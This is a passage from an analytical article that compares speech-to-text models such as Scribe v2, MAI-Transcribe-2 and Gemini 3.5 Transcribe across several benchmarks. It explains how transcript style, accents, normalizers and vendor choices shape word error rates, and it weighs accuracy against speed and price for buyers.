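The announcement makes a bolder claim, the lowest word error rate "on industry-standard benchmarks", but the only benchmark it shows is FLEURS. An outside test supports one earlier figure from ElevenLabs. *Meet Scribe* gave Scribe v1's accuracy in English as 96.7%, an error rate of 3.3%, and Mistral, a competitor, measured 3.29% on the English part of FLEURS. However, a good score on one dataset doesn't guarantee a good score on another. Scribe v1 had the lowest error rate of the seven models in Mistral's FLEURS test for Dutch, at 4.6%, but its error rate on Dutch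 audiobooks was 38%, while the other six models had rates between 8% and just over 10%.

ElevenLabs has not disclosed Scribe v2's architecture, size or training data, and it is unclear whether the model contains a large language model. Scribe v2 can use context to decide where supplied terms belong, which suggests a decoder with a good command of language, but a smaller decoder like Whisper's might manage that too. So nobody outside the company can say why Scribe v2 came first. It may have a better encoder, or ElevenLabs may have trained it on more recordings of the relevant kind or cleaned up its transcripts better.

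### Dedicated and general models

The February result doesn't show whether specializing in transcription helped Scribe v2 beat Gemini 3 Pro, a general model. The two come from different companies and were trained on different data, which could also explain the difference.

Mistral ran a better experiment with Voxtral Mini Transcribe, which has the same design and size as Voxtral Mini but was trained only on the transcription exercise. Specialization helped slightly on short clips, where the error rate was 0.4 points lower than Voxtral Mini's, but not on earnings calls, where it was about 0.1 points higher.

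Google's products offer another comparison. In August 2026 the company released Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, a dedicated model that covers over 85 languages. These were the November scores of several Google models on AA-WER, from Artificial Analysis:

| Model | Kind | AA-WER |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | Dedicated | 2.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high reasoning | General | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General | 2.9% |
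| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low reasoning | General | 3.6% |
| Chirp 3 | Dedicated | 4.3% |

The dedicated model leads Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview by 0.2 points, which is too little to rank the two reliably. The gap between Google's two dedicated models is much larger. Chirp 3, which was Google's previous transcription model according to the company's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*, is behind every general model in the table.

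Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) states that Google built Gemini 3.5 Transcribe on Gemini 3 Pro, so Transcribe also isn't an alternative to the general approach. Gemini 3 Pro is therefore the more natural comparison. It scored 2.9% in February, and the three other leading models that stayed in the ranking had improved by 0.1 or 0.2 points by November. If Gemini 3 Pro had improved as much, it would have scored 2.7% or 2.8%, so Google's extra work on transcription gained perhaps 0.1 or 0.2 points. This is a rough estimate, because Google doesn't describe that work or say whether it also made the model smaller.

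The bigger benefits of specialization may be speed and built-in options. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview comes close to the dedicated model's accuracy only at its high reasoning setting, where it is about 11 times slower. The dedicated model also has built-in options that a general model would need instructions for. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* lists speaker labels, a custom vocabulary of up to 1,000 terms and word-level timestamps, but warns that the timestamps make the transcript less accurate.

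Across all companies, dedicated transcription models now lead in accuracy. In November, 14 models had a lower error rate than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and judging by their names and makers, all 14 were transcription products. But the lower half of the ranking also includes many dedicated models, such as Rev AI at 5.9%, so a buyer can't assume that a dedicated model is accurate.

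## Checking the result against other tests

Scribe v2's word error rate is 2.3% on AA-WER but between 5.8% and 7.5% in other companies' tests. Hugging Face's public ranking had it at 5.83% on short English clips in late March 2026, according to *Open ASR Leaderboard*. Superwhisper, which makes a dictation app, reports 7.5% in *Speech to text benchmarks* (2026). AssemblyAI, which sells a competing service, advertises 5.87% for Scribe v2 and 4.35% for its own Universal-3.5 Pro. AssemblyAI's larger comparison from November, *Pre-recorded speech recognition, measured against the field* (2026), lists Scribe v2 at 6.4% or 7.2%, depending on the style of the reference transcripts.

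| Test | English recordings | Reference transcripts | Normalizer | Weights | Scribe v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-WER 2.0 | Voice-agent prompts, speeches, earnings calls | Corrected, largely verbatim | Whisper's rules with many additions | 50/25/25 | 2.3% |
| Open ASR Leaderboard, short clips | Eight public datasets, about 170 hours | As supplied with the datasets, in mixed styles | Close to Whisper's rules | Equal | 5.83% |
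| Superwhisper | Eight datasets, including meetings and earnings calls | Described as word-for-word | Not described | Equal | 7.5% |
| AssemblyAI, advertised | Four datasets | Apparently tidied | Not described | Equal | 5.87% |
| AssemblyAI, November | 10 datasets | Tidied | Whisper's rules | Equal | 6.4% |
| AssemblyAI, November | 17 datasets | Verbatim | Whisper's rules | Equal | 7.2% |

Two testers get roughly similar results when they use the same dataset. On the harder half of the LibriSpeech audiobooks, Superwhisper (2026) measured 2.5% for Scribe v2 and AssemblyAI measured 2.8%. On the AMI meetings, Superwhisper measured 11.0% and AssemblyAI 10.1%. The averages therefore differ mainly because the testers chose different recordings and transcripts. The Earnings-22 results show how much the transcripts and the choice of calls can matter. Superwhisper measured 8.0%, while AssemblyAI measured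 7.1% on one selection of calls and 10.2% on the full set. Artificial Analysis measured 4.1% on its six calls with corrected transcripts.

### Hugging Face's ranking

Six models had a lower error rate than Scribe v2 on the Open ASR Leaderboard's short clips: Cohere Transcribe (5.42%), Zoom Scribe v1 (5.47%), two versions of IBM's Granite Speech (5.52% and 5.76%), NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen (5.63%) and Qwen3 ASR 1.7B (5.76%). As on AA-WER, Scribe v2 had a lower error rate than Voxtral Small (6.62%) and Whisper Large v3 (7.44%). The paper gives no result for Gemini 3 Pro.

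Hugging Face hosts open models, so it benefits when they do well. Three of the paper's authors work at NVIDIA, which had 18 of the 86 models, more than any other organization. But the evaluation scripts are public, so unfair treatment would be hard to hide.

Differences in the test data roughly explain much of the gap between the leaderboard's 5.83% and AA-WER's 2.3%. The leaderboard's average includes the AMI meetings, which Artificial Analysis dropped. If Scribe v2 scored 11.0% on them, as in Superwhisper's test, its average on the other seven datasets is 5.1%. Artificial Analysis also corrected two of those seven, VoxPopuli and Earnings22, which lowered the average model's error rate by 3.5 and 5.6 points. If Scribe v2's error rates fell by the same amounts, its average would be about 3.8%. The rest of the gap probably comes from harder material on the leaderboard, such as podcasts and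 YouTube videos, and from the prompts in AA-AgentTalk, which make up half of AA-WER and on which Scribe v2 scored only 1.6%.

That explains the higher error rate but not the lower rank. Some of the models above Scribe v2 have learned VoxPopuli's transcription mistakes, but VoxPopuli is only one of eight datasets, so the effect on their averages is limited. Copying those mistakes lowered Cohere Transcribe's error rate on VoxPopuli by about 0.9 points and its average by 0.11 points, while its lead over Scribe v2 is 0.41 points. Similar copying on other datasets could account for more of that lead.

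Hugging Face also ranks models on recordings longer than 30 seconds, and there Scribe v2 came first:

| Model | Short clips | Long recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe v2 | 5.83% | 7.32% |
| Universal-3 Pro | 6.21% | 8.34% |
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.42% | 9.73% |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B V3 | 6.32% | 10.7% |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | 5.63% | 11.2% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 7.44% | 11.2% |

In a November 2025 article about the *Open ASR Leaderboard*, Hugging Face suggested that commercial services do better on long recordings because of better methods for splitting the audio, tuning for particular fields or other engineering.

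Transcription style is another likely reason. All four long-form datasets have reference transcripts that keep at least some disfluencies, such as fillers, repetitions and false starts, compared with only four of the eight short-form datasets. A model that writes down every repeated word would score worse on the other four short-form datasets, and AssemblyAI's results suggest that Scribe v2 does this.

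### Superwhisper's eight datasets

S1 Voice, Superwhisper's own transcription model, came first in the company's test with 6.6%. Superwhisper has a reason to put its own model first, but less reason to make Scribe v2 look bad, because its app also offers that model. Scribe v2 came second, ahead of OpenAI's GPT Transcribe (7.8%) and Gemini 3.5 Transcribe (8.2%).

Superwhisper reports these error rates for Scribe v2:

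| Dataset | WER |
|---|---|
| LibriSpeech Other (audiobooks) | 2.5% |
| Common Voice, sentences read by Australians | 2.8% |
| Loquacious (conversation) | 6.9% |
| Sentences with names that sound like common words | 7.2% |
| Earnings-22 | 8.0% |
| Common Voice, unscripted speech | 9.5% |
| AMI meetings | 11.0% |
| Earnings-22, with a list of expected names | 12.5% |

The earnings calls count twice, so they make up a quarter of the average. Without the second entry, Scribe v2's average would be 6.8% instead of 7.5%. The second entry's error rate is puzzling, because the model was given a list of the right names, which should lower it. The model did find 96.3% of the names. Perhaps Superwhisper used different, harder excerpts for that run, or the list led the model to write names where the speaker said something else.

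### AssemblyAI and the style of the transcript

The 5.87% that AssemblyAI advertises is the average of four datasets, which AssemblyAI lists separately:

| Dataset | Scribe v2 | Universal-3.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic medical speech | 0.41% | 0.33% |
| English with Indian accents | 5.92% | 5.19% |
| General speech | 7.19% | 6.24% |
| Webinars | 9.96% | 5.63% |
| Average | 5.87% | 4.35% |

About 70% of Universal-3.5 Pro's lead comes from the webinars. In its November comparison, AssemblyAI scored webinars against both tidied and verbatim transcripts, and Scribe v2 won on the verbatim ones. AssemblyAI did the same for three other kinds of recording. Its descriptions match in both tests, so these are apparently the same recordings:

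| Recordings | Scribe v2, tidied | Scribe v2, verbatim | Universal-3.5 Pro, tidied | Universal-3.5 Pro, verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webinars | 9.9% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| General audio | 11.2% | 6.4% | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| News broadcasts | 6.5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Noisy speech | 14.3% | 9.0% | 10.9% | 6.3% |

Across these four, Universal-3.5 Pro leads by an average of 3.0 points on the tidied transcripts and 0.5 points on the verbatim ones. If the advertised comparison used the verbatim webinar scores, the two models would be almost level, at 4.3% for Scribe v2 and 4.2% for Universal-3.5 Pro.

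One of AssemblyAI's sample clips shows the difference in style. The reader seems to stumble over "cyclists". Scribe v2 transcribes this as "cl-cy-cyclists", while both AssemblyAI models write just "cyclists".

Across all the datasets in the November comparison, Universal-3.5 Pro also beats Scribe v2 on the tidied transcripts (5.0% to 6.4%) but loses to it on the verbatim ones (8.0% to 7.2%). Cohere Transcribe ties for first place on the tidied transcripts with 5.0% but has an error rate of 9.8% on the verbatim ones, which is consistent with its drop from first on Hugging Face's short clips to fifth on the long recordings.

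Transcription style is unlikely to explain most of Scribe v2's overall lead on AA-WER. Artificial Analysis keeps repetitions in its references, which probably helped Scribe v2 on the earnings calls. But its lead was largest on AA-AgentTalk, where people read prepared prompts and are less likely to repeat themselves.

AssemblyAI released a newer model, AssemblyAI-STT-3.7, in November. It has a lower word error rate than Scribe v2 on the verbatim transcripts, 6.5% to 7.2%, but most of this lead comes from recordings that outsiders can't easily check. On the eight datasets that AssemblyAI names, such as AMI and Earnings-21, its model averages 8.9% and Scribe v2 averages 9.1%. On the other nine, which AssemblyAI describes but doesn't name, the averages are 4.5% and 5.5%. AssemblyAI may have chosen recordings that resemble its customers' audio and trained its model to transcribe that kind of audio.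 That would be sensible product development, but it would also favor its model in the test.

### Accents

AssemblyAI also tested English read aloud by British speakers and by native speakers of French and Spanish, along with Indian speakers. AssemblyAI gives a separate error rate for each accent:

| Model | British | French | Indian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe v2 | 5.5% | 8.0% | 5.8% | 8.9% |
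| Universal-3.5 Pro | 5.3% | 8.3% | 5.3% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 6.3% | 11.3% | 6.5% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 5.7% | 11.8% | 16.8% | 12.8% |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B V3 | 7.7% | 18.0% | 6.9% | 21.2% |
| Nova-3 | 9.3% | 20.3% | 8.2% | 19.8% |

Scribe v2 has the lowest average error rate, 7.0%, though AssemblyAI counts this as a tie with its own two models at 7.1%. Parakeet is about one percentage point behind Scribe v2 on Indian accents but 12 points behind on Spanish ones, so a single average for "accented English" would be of little use to a company whose callers are mostly from Mexico.

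Some of GPT-4o Transcribe's 16.8% error rate on Indian accents may come from detecting the wrong language. AssemblyAI let most services detect the language themselves, and a service that misidentifies English as Hindi will get nearly every word in a clip wrong. The same problem may explain why Soniox scored 53.48% on Indian accents in AssemblyAI's advertised comparison, which put it last overall, but less than 8% on each of the other three datasets. A company that knows its callers speak English can avoid this problem by setting the language.

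African accents have had less attention. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) points out that the public datasets on the Open ASR Leaderboard contain mostly North American and British English. The private recordings that Hugging Face added in May had no African accents, but in November it added two African varieties with the company Liva AI, as Bezzam (2026) announced in *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*. For a company with callers in Cairo or Lagos, results on these recordings are a better guide than AA-WER, which combines 17 accent groups into one score.

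### Names, amounts and codes

Because word error rate counts all errors equally, some testers score critical details separately. In December, Hugging Face added Voice Code Bench, a test of such details built by the company Besimple, to its Open ASR Leaderboard. The test's 300 recordings of English workplace speech contain 1,482 marked values, such as phone numbers, file paths and dollar amounts (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026, *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*).

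Whisper Large v3 and Parakeet TDT 0.6B V3 both had a word error rate near 10% on these recordings, but Whisper got 87.31% of the values right (about 188 wrong) and Parakeet got 78.81% (about 314 wrong). Parakeet has the lower word error rate on the leaderboard's ordinary short clips, so a buyer choosing between the two by that ranking would pick the model that gets more values wrong.

The recordings contain about five values each. If errors were independent, Whisper would get all five right in about 51% of such recordings (0.873⁵) and Parakeet in about 30%. But errors tend to cluster in difficult recordings, so both shares are probably higher. Still, a task that needs several correct values will fail much more often than one that needs a single value.

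Qwen3.8-27B, a language model, checks whether each value is right. It gives credit if a reader could recover the value from the transcript, so a command-line option such as "--dry-run" can be spelled out in words. This avoids many of the formatting problems that a normalizer must handle with rules, but the judge can make mistakes. The recordings, the scoring code and the exact version of the judge are public, so others can check its decisions.

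AssemblyAI's results show what can go wrong when a test of this kind handles formatting badly. On 18,700 recordings with about 57,000 names, numbers and other details, Scribe v2 missed a smaller share of personal names (11.3%), medical terms (8.7%), email addresses and web addresses than any other model. But it missed 66.2% of monetary amounts and 47.2% of phone numbers, while Universal-3.5 Pro missed 26.3% and 13.4%. Scribe v2 probably wrote many numbers in a form that the scoring program did not accept, since the model that best recognizes medical terms is unlikely to mishear nearly half of all phone numbers. AssemblyAI warns that differences in style still affect this measure.

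AssemblyAI's separate test of live transcription for voice agents supports this explanation. In September, AssemblyAI reported that Deepgram's Nova-3 got 91.7% of phone numbers wrong, but by late November the figure was 4.3%. Speechmatics' better model went from 85.6% to 3.3%. Two companies are unlikely to have improved this much on phone numbers at the same time, and AssemblyAI says it changed how it matches spelled-out details such as digits written as words.

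In the November version of that live test, AssemblyAI also gave its own newest models an advantage. For each call, they received a list of up to 50 words that included the names and technical terms expected in that call, taken from the reference transcript. Competitors' models received no lists. With the list, AssemblyAI's model for voice agents got 11.1% of the details wrong, compared with 15.2% for the best competitor. *Independent speech-to-text benchmarks for voice agents* (Lange, 2026), an article on AssemblyAI's website, gives 13.2% for the same model, presumably without the list, which would cut the lead by about half. AssemblyAI discloses the lists in a note below the results, which a reader who looks only at the ranking would miss.

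Pipecat, an open-source project for building voice agents, uses a language model to count only the mistakes that change the meaning in 1,000 recordings from conversations with agents. Among live models, Lange quotes error rates of 0.95% for Universal-3.5 Pro Realtime, 1.37% for Nova-3 and 3.13% for Scribe v2 Realtime. The last two were in the opposite order in AssemblyAI's September test of live models, where Scribe v2 Realtime had an ordinary error rate of 7.0% and Nova-3 had 8.6%. The two tests used different recordings, so the way of counting may not be the only reason for the reversal. These results are also weak evidence about the batch version of Scribe v2 that came first on AA-WER.

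### Testing on one's own recordings

None of these tests uses a particular company's callers, microphones or product names. Even Lange, whose article promotes AssemblyAI's results, advises buyers to test models on their own traffic. A useful test needs a few hundred minutes of audio and some careful work by hand:

1. Draw whole calls at random from recent recordings, and keep the bad lines and one-word answers. If a small group of callers is important, draw extra calls from that group and report its results separately. A hundred calls of two minutes contain about 30,000 words. At an error rate of 5%, the margin for the difference between two models is then about ±0.35 points if errors are independent, or ±0.7 points if the true margin is twice as wide. This is enough to separate models that are a full point apart, but not models as close as the top two on AA-WER.

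2. Decide whether the transcripts should be verbatim or tidied, based on what the company will use them for, and write down the rules. Two people then transcribe each call separately from the audio, without a model's draft, which could influence them. A third person listens to every passage where they disagree. If nobody can settle a passage, accept both versions or leave it out for all models. It is also worth scoring one person's transcript against the other's. If they differ in 2% of the words, a half-point gap between two models could easily depend on the third person's decisions.

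3. Fix the normalizer before looking at any model's output. The public Whisper rules are a good starting point, with additions for the company's own codes and product names. Someone who adds rules after seeing the results will tend to excuse the formatting of whichever model they have studied most closely. If a serious fault turns up later, correct it for every model and report the scores before and after.

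4. Send every model the same files, in the audio format and with the settings that the company plans to use. Decide beforehand how to count failures. AssemblyAI leaves out files for which a service returned no usable transcript, as long as they make up no more than 10% of a dataset. For a customer, a missing transcript is a total loss. If a service returns nothing for calls with 5% of the words and gets 4% of the rest wrong, its error rate is 4% without the failures and 8.8% with them.

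5. Divide all word errors by all reference words for each model, and check the lead by resampling whole calls. Then read the passages where the models differ most. A large gap may come from one dropped call or a formatting rule that nobody thought of.

6. Score the critical values separately. Mark every amount, date, name and code in the reference transcripts that the company would act on, and count a value as right only if all of it is right. A program can compare most numbers and codes, but a person should check the ones it rejects, since "fifty dollars" and "$50" are the same amount. With 300 values and about 90% of them right, the margin between two models is almost ±5 points even if errors are independent, so this score may need additional calls chosen for the values they contain. Those calls should not count toward the word error rate, because they are no longer a random sample. Report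 amounts, names and codes separately too, since a wrong refund usually costs more than a misspelled name.

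## Choosing a service by accuracy, speed and price

On 24 November 2026, nine months after it came first, Scribe v2 shared seventh place. None of the six models ahead of it was in February's top five. The 13 most accurate services for batch transcription, according to Artificial Analysis, were:

| Place | Model | Developer | AA-WER | Speed factor | Price per 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
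| 1 | Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview | Alibaba | 1.7% | 20.0 | $2.82 |
| 2 | Scribe v3 | ElevenLabs | 1.9% | 55.9 | $3.33 |
| 3= | MAI-Transcribe-2 | Microsoft | 2.0% | 341.6 | $1.67 |
| 3= | Xing-Audio4.0-ASR-Preview | China Telecom | 2.0% | 16.1 | $1.51 |
| 5= | Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 | Mistral | 2.1% | 48.5 | $4.00 |
| 5= | Zoom Scribe V2.1 Pro | Zoom | 2.1% | 187.9 | $5.83 |
| 7= | Scribe v2 | ElevenLabs | 2.2% | 85.5 | $3.67 |
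| 7= | Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 | Mistral | 2.2% | 83.1 | $3.50 |
| 9 | Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 | SpaceXAI | 2.3% | 160.6 | $1.67 |
| 10 | MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | Microsoft | 2.4% | 79.6 | $6.00 |
| 11= | AssemblyAI-STT-3.7 | AssemblyAI | 2.5% | 108.6 | $3.50 |
| 11= | StepAudio 3 ASR | StepFun | 2.5% | 84.7 | $6.67 |
| 13 | Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | Google | 2.6% | 102.5 | $5.00 |

The first nine models are within 0.6 points of one another, the same as the gap between first and second in February. With the doubled margins used for the February scores, two models with error rates near 2% must be about 0.3 points apart to be distinguishable. Alibaba's 0.2-point lead over Scribe v3 could therefore be due to chance, but its 0.5-point lead over Scribe v2 very probably isn't.

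Rankings change quickly now that the scores are so close. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe lands #5* (2026) reported that the model ranked fifth, with a score of 2.6%, when Google released it in August. Three months later, it had the same score but ranked thirteenth.

Scribe v3 costs 9% less than Scribe v2 and is probably more accurate, though it is about a third slower. An ElevenLabs customer who doesn't mind waiting longer for each file has little reason to stay with Scribe v2.

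### The change in StepAudio 3 ASR's score

On 22 September, Artificial Analysis announced that StepAudio 3 ASR, from the Chinese startup StepFun, had taken first place with an error rate of 1.7%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026) quotes the announcement, which gives 4.7% for the company's previous model, StepAudio 2.5 ASR. By 24 November, the new model's error rate had risen to 2.5%, while the old model's was still 4.7%.

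Artificial Analysis doesn't explain the change on its ranking page, and the version history in its methodology lists no revision since May. A new normalizer or a corrected transcript would probably have changed the older model's score too. More likely, StepFun changed the service it offers under the same name, or Artificial Analysis ran the model again and got a different result.

A single recording could make a second run differ by the full 0.8 points. Each earnings call counts for about 4% of AA-WER, so missing an extra fifth of the words in one call would raise the total by that much. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened or whether the model got worse across the whole test. A buyer who chose StepAudio 3 ASR in September because it ranked first would now be paying $6.67 per 1,000 minutes, four times the price of MAI-Transcribe-2, which has a lower error rate.

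### How Artificial Analysis measures speed and price

The speed factor is the length of a recording divided by the time the service takes to return the transcript:

speed factor = audio duration ÷ response time

At a speed factor of 20, a minute of audio takes three seconds to transcribe. The response time includes network delay, and the published figure is the median over the last seven days. A one-hour recording would take about three minutes with Alibaba's model, 64 seconds with Scribe v3, 42 seconds with Scribe v2 and 11 seconds with MAI-Transcribe-2, if each kept its usual speed on a file that long.

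These speeds change more than the error rates do. At its launch on 3 September, MAI-Transcribe-2 ran at about 411 times real time, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 hits near-top accuracy* (2026). By November it had slowed to 342. Microsoft AI had advertised it as 10 times faster than OpenAI's GPT-Transcribe, 7 times faster than Scribe v2 and 5 times faster than Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, based on Artificial Analysis's tests. By November those ratios had fallen to 5.4, 4.0 and 3.3, mostly because the competitors had sped up.

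Price is harder to compare because companies bill in different ways. Some charge per minute of audio, and Artificial Analysis uses their published price. Others charge for processing time or tokens, so Artificial Analysis runs sample audio through them and converts the bill into a price per 1,000 minutes. If a service requires a subscription, Artificial Analysis uses the plan with the lowest upfront cost that can realistically handle 1,000 minutes a month. A company with 100,000 minutes a month may need a different plan.

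When a service bills by the token, more reasoning raises the price, because the customer also pays for the reasoning text the model generates before its answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview costs $18.15 per 1,000 minutes of audio at its high reasoning setting and $7.72 at its low one. Google's dedicated transcription model, Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, costs less than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at either setting.

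An open model's price, speed and accuracy depend on which company hosts it. Whisper Large v3 Turbo costs $0.67 from Groq and $15.00 from Telnyx. Groq's version is also 12 times faster and has a lower error rate, 4.6% compared with 5.5%.

### A month with 100,000 minutes of audio

Suppose a company records 100,000 minutes of calls a month and transcribes them afterward. At 150 words a minute, that is 15 million words. The monthly figures for five services, at the November prices and speeds, would be:

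| Service | Cost | Processing time, one file after another | Expected wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview | $282 | 83 hours | 255,000 |
| Scribe v3 | $333 | 30 hours | 285,000 |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | $167 | 5 hours | 300,000 |
| Scribe v2 | $367 | 19 hours | 330,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | $110 | 18 hours | 510,000 |

The last column assumes that the calls are as easy to transcribe as the recordings in AA-WER, but they are probably harder. Scribe v2 had error rates of about 6% to 7% in other companies' tests, and at 7% it would get more than a million words wrong. The differences between the services would probably grow too, although not necessarily in proportion.

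All five services are fast enough for this volume. Even Alibaba's model, the slowest, would need only 83 of the roughly 730 hours in a month, and most customers can send several files at once. Speed matters more when someone is waiting for a particular transcript, as when a doctor wants to check a note before the next patient comes in.

The bills are small compared with the cost of correcting the transcripts. Suppose an employee who costs $20 an hour takes five seconds to find and fix each error. Choosing MAI-Transcribe-2 over Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview adds $57 to the monthly bill and avoids 210,000 errors, which would take 292 hours and $5,800 to correct. Switching from MAI-Transcribe-2 to Alibaba's model adds another $115 and avoids 45,000 errors, which would cost about $1,250 to correct.

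That second saving is less certain, because it depends on a gap of only 0.3 points. If the true gap were 0.1 points, the company would avoid 15,000 errors and save about $420 of work, still more than the extra $115. The company would lose money if the two models were equally accurate.

But few companies correct every transcript. If the calls only feed a search index, most errors cost nothing, and the cheaper service may be good enough. If a program issues refunds based on the transcripts, a few wrong amounts could cost more than the transcription bill.

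### Services that no other beats on both accuracy and price

A service isn't worth considering on accuracy and price alone if another is at least as good on both and better on one. Removing all such services from the November ranking leaves six:

| Service | Price per 1,000 minutes | AA-WER |
|---|---|---|
| transcribe-03-2026 (Cohere) | $0.00 | 4.6% |
| Modulate STT Batch English VFast | $0.42 | 4.2% |
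| Voxtral Mini, hosted by DeepInfra | $1.00 | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | $1.10 | 3.4% |
| Xing-Audio4.0-ASR-Preview | $1.51 | 2.0% |
| Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview | $2.82 | 1.7% |

Upgrading from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview to China Telecom's Xing-Audio4.0 is the best value, because it adds 41 cents per 1,000 minutes and removes about 40% of the errors. The next upgrade adds $1.31 and removes another 15%. Cohere's price is zero, but a free service may limit how much audio a customer can send.

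Paying more than $2.82 doesn't buy more accuracy on this test. Every service that costs $10 or more has an error rate of at least 2.7%, and the eight most accurate services all cost less than $6.

MAI-Transcribe-2 narrowly misses the list. It has the same rounded error rate as Xing-Audio4.0 and costs 16 cents more per 1,000 minutes, or $16 a month for the company above, but it is 21 times faster. When speed is also considered, it is among the best choices. So is Scribe v3, which is less accurate and more expensive than Alibaba's model but almost three times as fast.

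MAI-Transcribe-2 also matches or beats all nine models below it in the ranking on accuracy, speed and price. Scribe v2, one of the nine, costs more than twice as much and runs at a quarter of the speed. Microsoft's model was therefore the most sensible to try first for English batch transcription in November. The two more accurate models are worth the extra money if errors are expensive, but Alibaba's is a preview that the company may change or withdraw.

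The low price may not last, because Microsoft AI described $0.10 an hour ($1.67 per 1,000 minutes) as a limited offer until the end of the year. If Microsoft went back to the $6.00 per 1,000 minutes it charges for MAI-Transcribe-1.5, the monthly bill for 100,000 minutes would rise from $167 to $600, well above what Scribe v3 would cost.

On 3 December, Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026) announced a public preview of the successor to MAI-Transcribe-2 at the same $0.10 an hour, this time without mentioning an end date. Microsoft says the new model is twice as fast as its predecessor, transcribing an hour of audio in under six seconds, and more accurate than Scribe v3 on Artificial Analysis. That would mean an AA-WER below 1.9%, but the company gives no figure.

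The speed comparisons have changed again too. Microsoft says MAI-Transcribe-2.5 runs at 7.5 times the speed of Scribe v3, 8.7 times that of GPT-Transcribe and 3.7 times that of Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, according to IT之家's *全球最佳转录AI模型* (2026). Multiplying each ratio by that competitor's November speed should give the same speed factor for MAI-Transcribe-2.5, but the three results differ, ranging from 379 to 553. Some of the competitors' speeds must have changed in less than two weeks, so a buyer should check them on the day of the decision.

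### How AA-WER Streaming times a live transcript

A voice agent needs the caller's words as soon as the caller stops talking, because any delay in the transcript delays the reply. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis added AA-WER Streaming, which measures both accuracy and delay on the same eight hours of audio as the batch test.

Streaming models first send *partial* transcripts, which are early guesses that may still change, and then *final* ones, which won't. For example, if a caller says "I need to renew my card," the model may first send the partial "I need a new". It can then use the later words "my card" to correct this and send "I need to renew my card" as the final text.

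According to Microsoft, its Azure speech service shows partial results immediately, while a more powerful second pass examines a longer stretch of audio and corrects mistakes before the service returns the final text.

The test works as follows:

1. Artificial Analysis plays each recording to the service in real time, usually in pieces of 20 milliseconds.
2. A separate program, SileroVAD, listens for the moment when the speech ends.
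3. At that moment, Artificial Analysis asks the model for a final transcript and starts the clock.
4. The clock stops when the next final transcript arrives. If the model has already sent its last final text, that version counts.
5. Artificial Analysis scores all the final text against the reference transcript in the usual way.

It also records when the first text of either kind arrives after speech ends, and scores the transcript as it stands at that point.

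Many services support the request in the third step. Smallest AI's streaming service, for example, labels each message to show whether its text is final. When the speaker pauses, the customer can send a "finalize" command, and the service returns the final text for that turn and keeps the connection open.

Some models don't accept such a request and instead detect when the speaker has finished. Artificial Analysis waits up to two seconds for a final transcript from these models and uses a partial one if none arrives. Their delays include the time this detection takes, so they aren't strictly comparable with those of other models.

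The measured delay also excludes part of the caller's wait. A detector needs some silence to distinguish the end of speech from a pause, and after the transcript arrives, the agent still has to generate a reply and speak it. If those steps take a second in total, a caller will hardly notice whether the transcript took 0.07 or 0.14 seconds. The published delays are also averages, so a service that usually answers in a tenth of a second but sometimes takes two seconds could rank well and still annoy callers.

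### Scribe v2 Realtime and its rivals

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-WER Streaming, our new benchmark measuring streaming Speech to Text models* (2026), dated 2 June, has ElevenLabs and Cartesia almost level in accuracy. Cartesia's Ink-2 appears twice, once with the model judging from the speaker's words whether a turn is over ("semantic endpoints") and once with an outside signal ("external endpoints"):

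| Model | Final text: WER | Final text: delay | First text: WER | First text: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink-2, semantic endpoints | 3.59% | 0.21 s | not given | not given |
| Scribe v2 Realtime | 3.64% | 0.14 s | 3.65% | 0.13 s |
| Ink-2, external endpoints | 3.66% | 0.09 s | 4.33% | 0.07 s |
| Nova-3 Realtime (Deepgram) | 6.7% | 0.06 s | 6.69% | 0.06 s |
| Flux (Deepgram) | 7.36% | 0.02 s | 7.36% | 0.02 s |

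The first three services are far too close in final-text accuracy to rank. Ink-2 was faster than Scribe v2 Realtime when given an outside signal, and it cost $4 per 1,000 minutes instead of $6.50. Scribe v2 Realtime had more accurate first text and the lowest error rate, 2.8%, on the voice-agent prompts in AA-AgentTalk. But Ink-2's lower price probably made it the better choice for an agent that acts on the final text of ordinary requests.

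Flux returned its text in 0.02 seconds but made twice as many errors as the leaders. This is a poor trade-off for most voice agents, because the caller waits about 0.1 seconds less but may have to repeat a whole sentence.

On average, the final text was only 0.7 points more accurate than the first, but a few models improved much more. The word error rate of Mistral's Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime fell from 9.6% to 5.3%, and that of OpenAI's GPT Realtime Whisper fell from 7.5% to 5.1%. With these models, a developer could use the first text to start looking up a customer's account and wait for the final text before changing the account.

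Artificial Analysis also suggests using the first text for simple replies such as "yes" or "no". Its test can't measure how well that works, because AA-AgentTalk has no clips that short.

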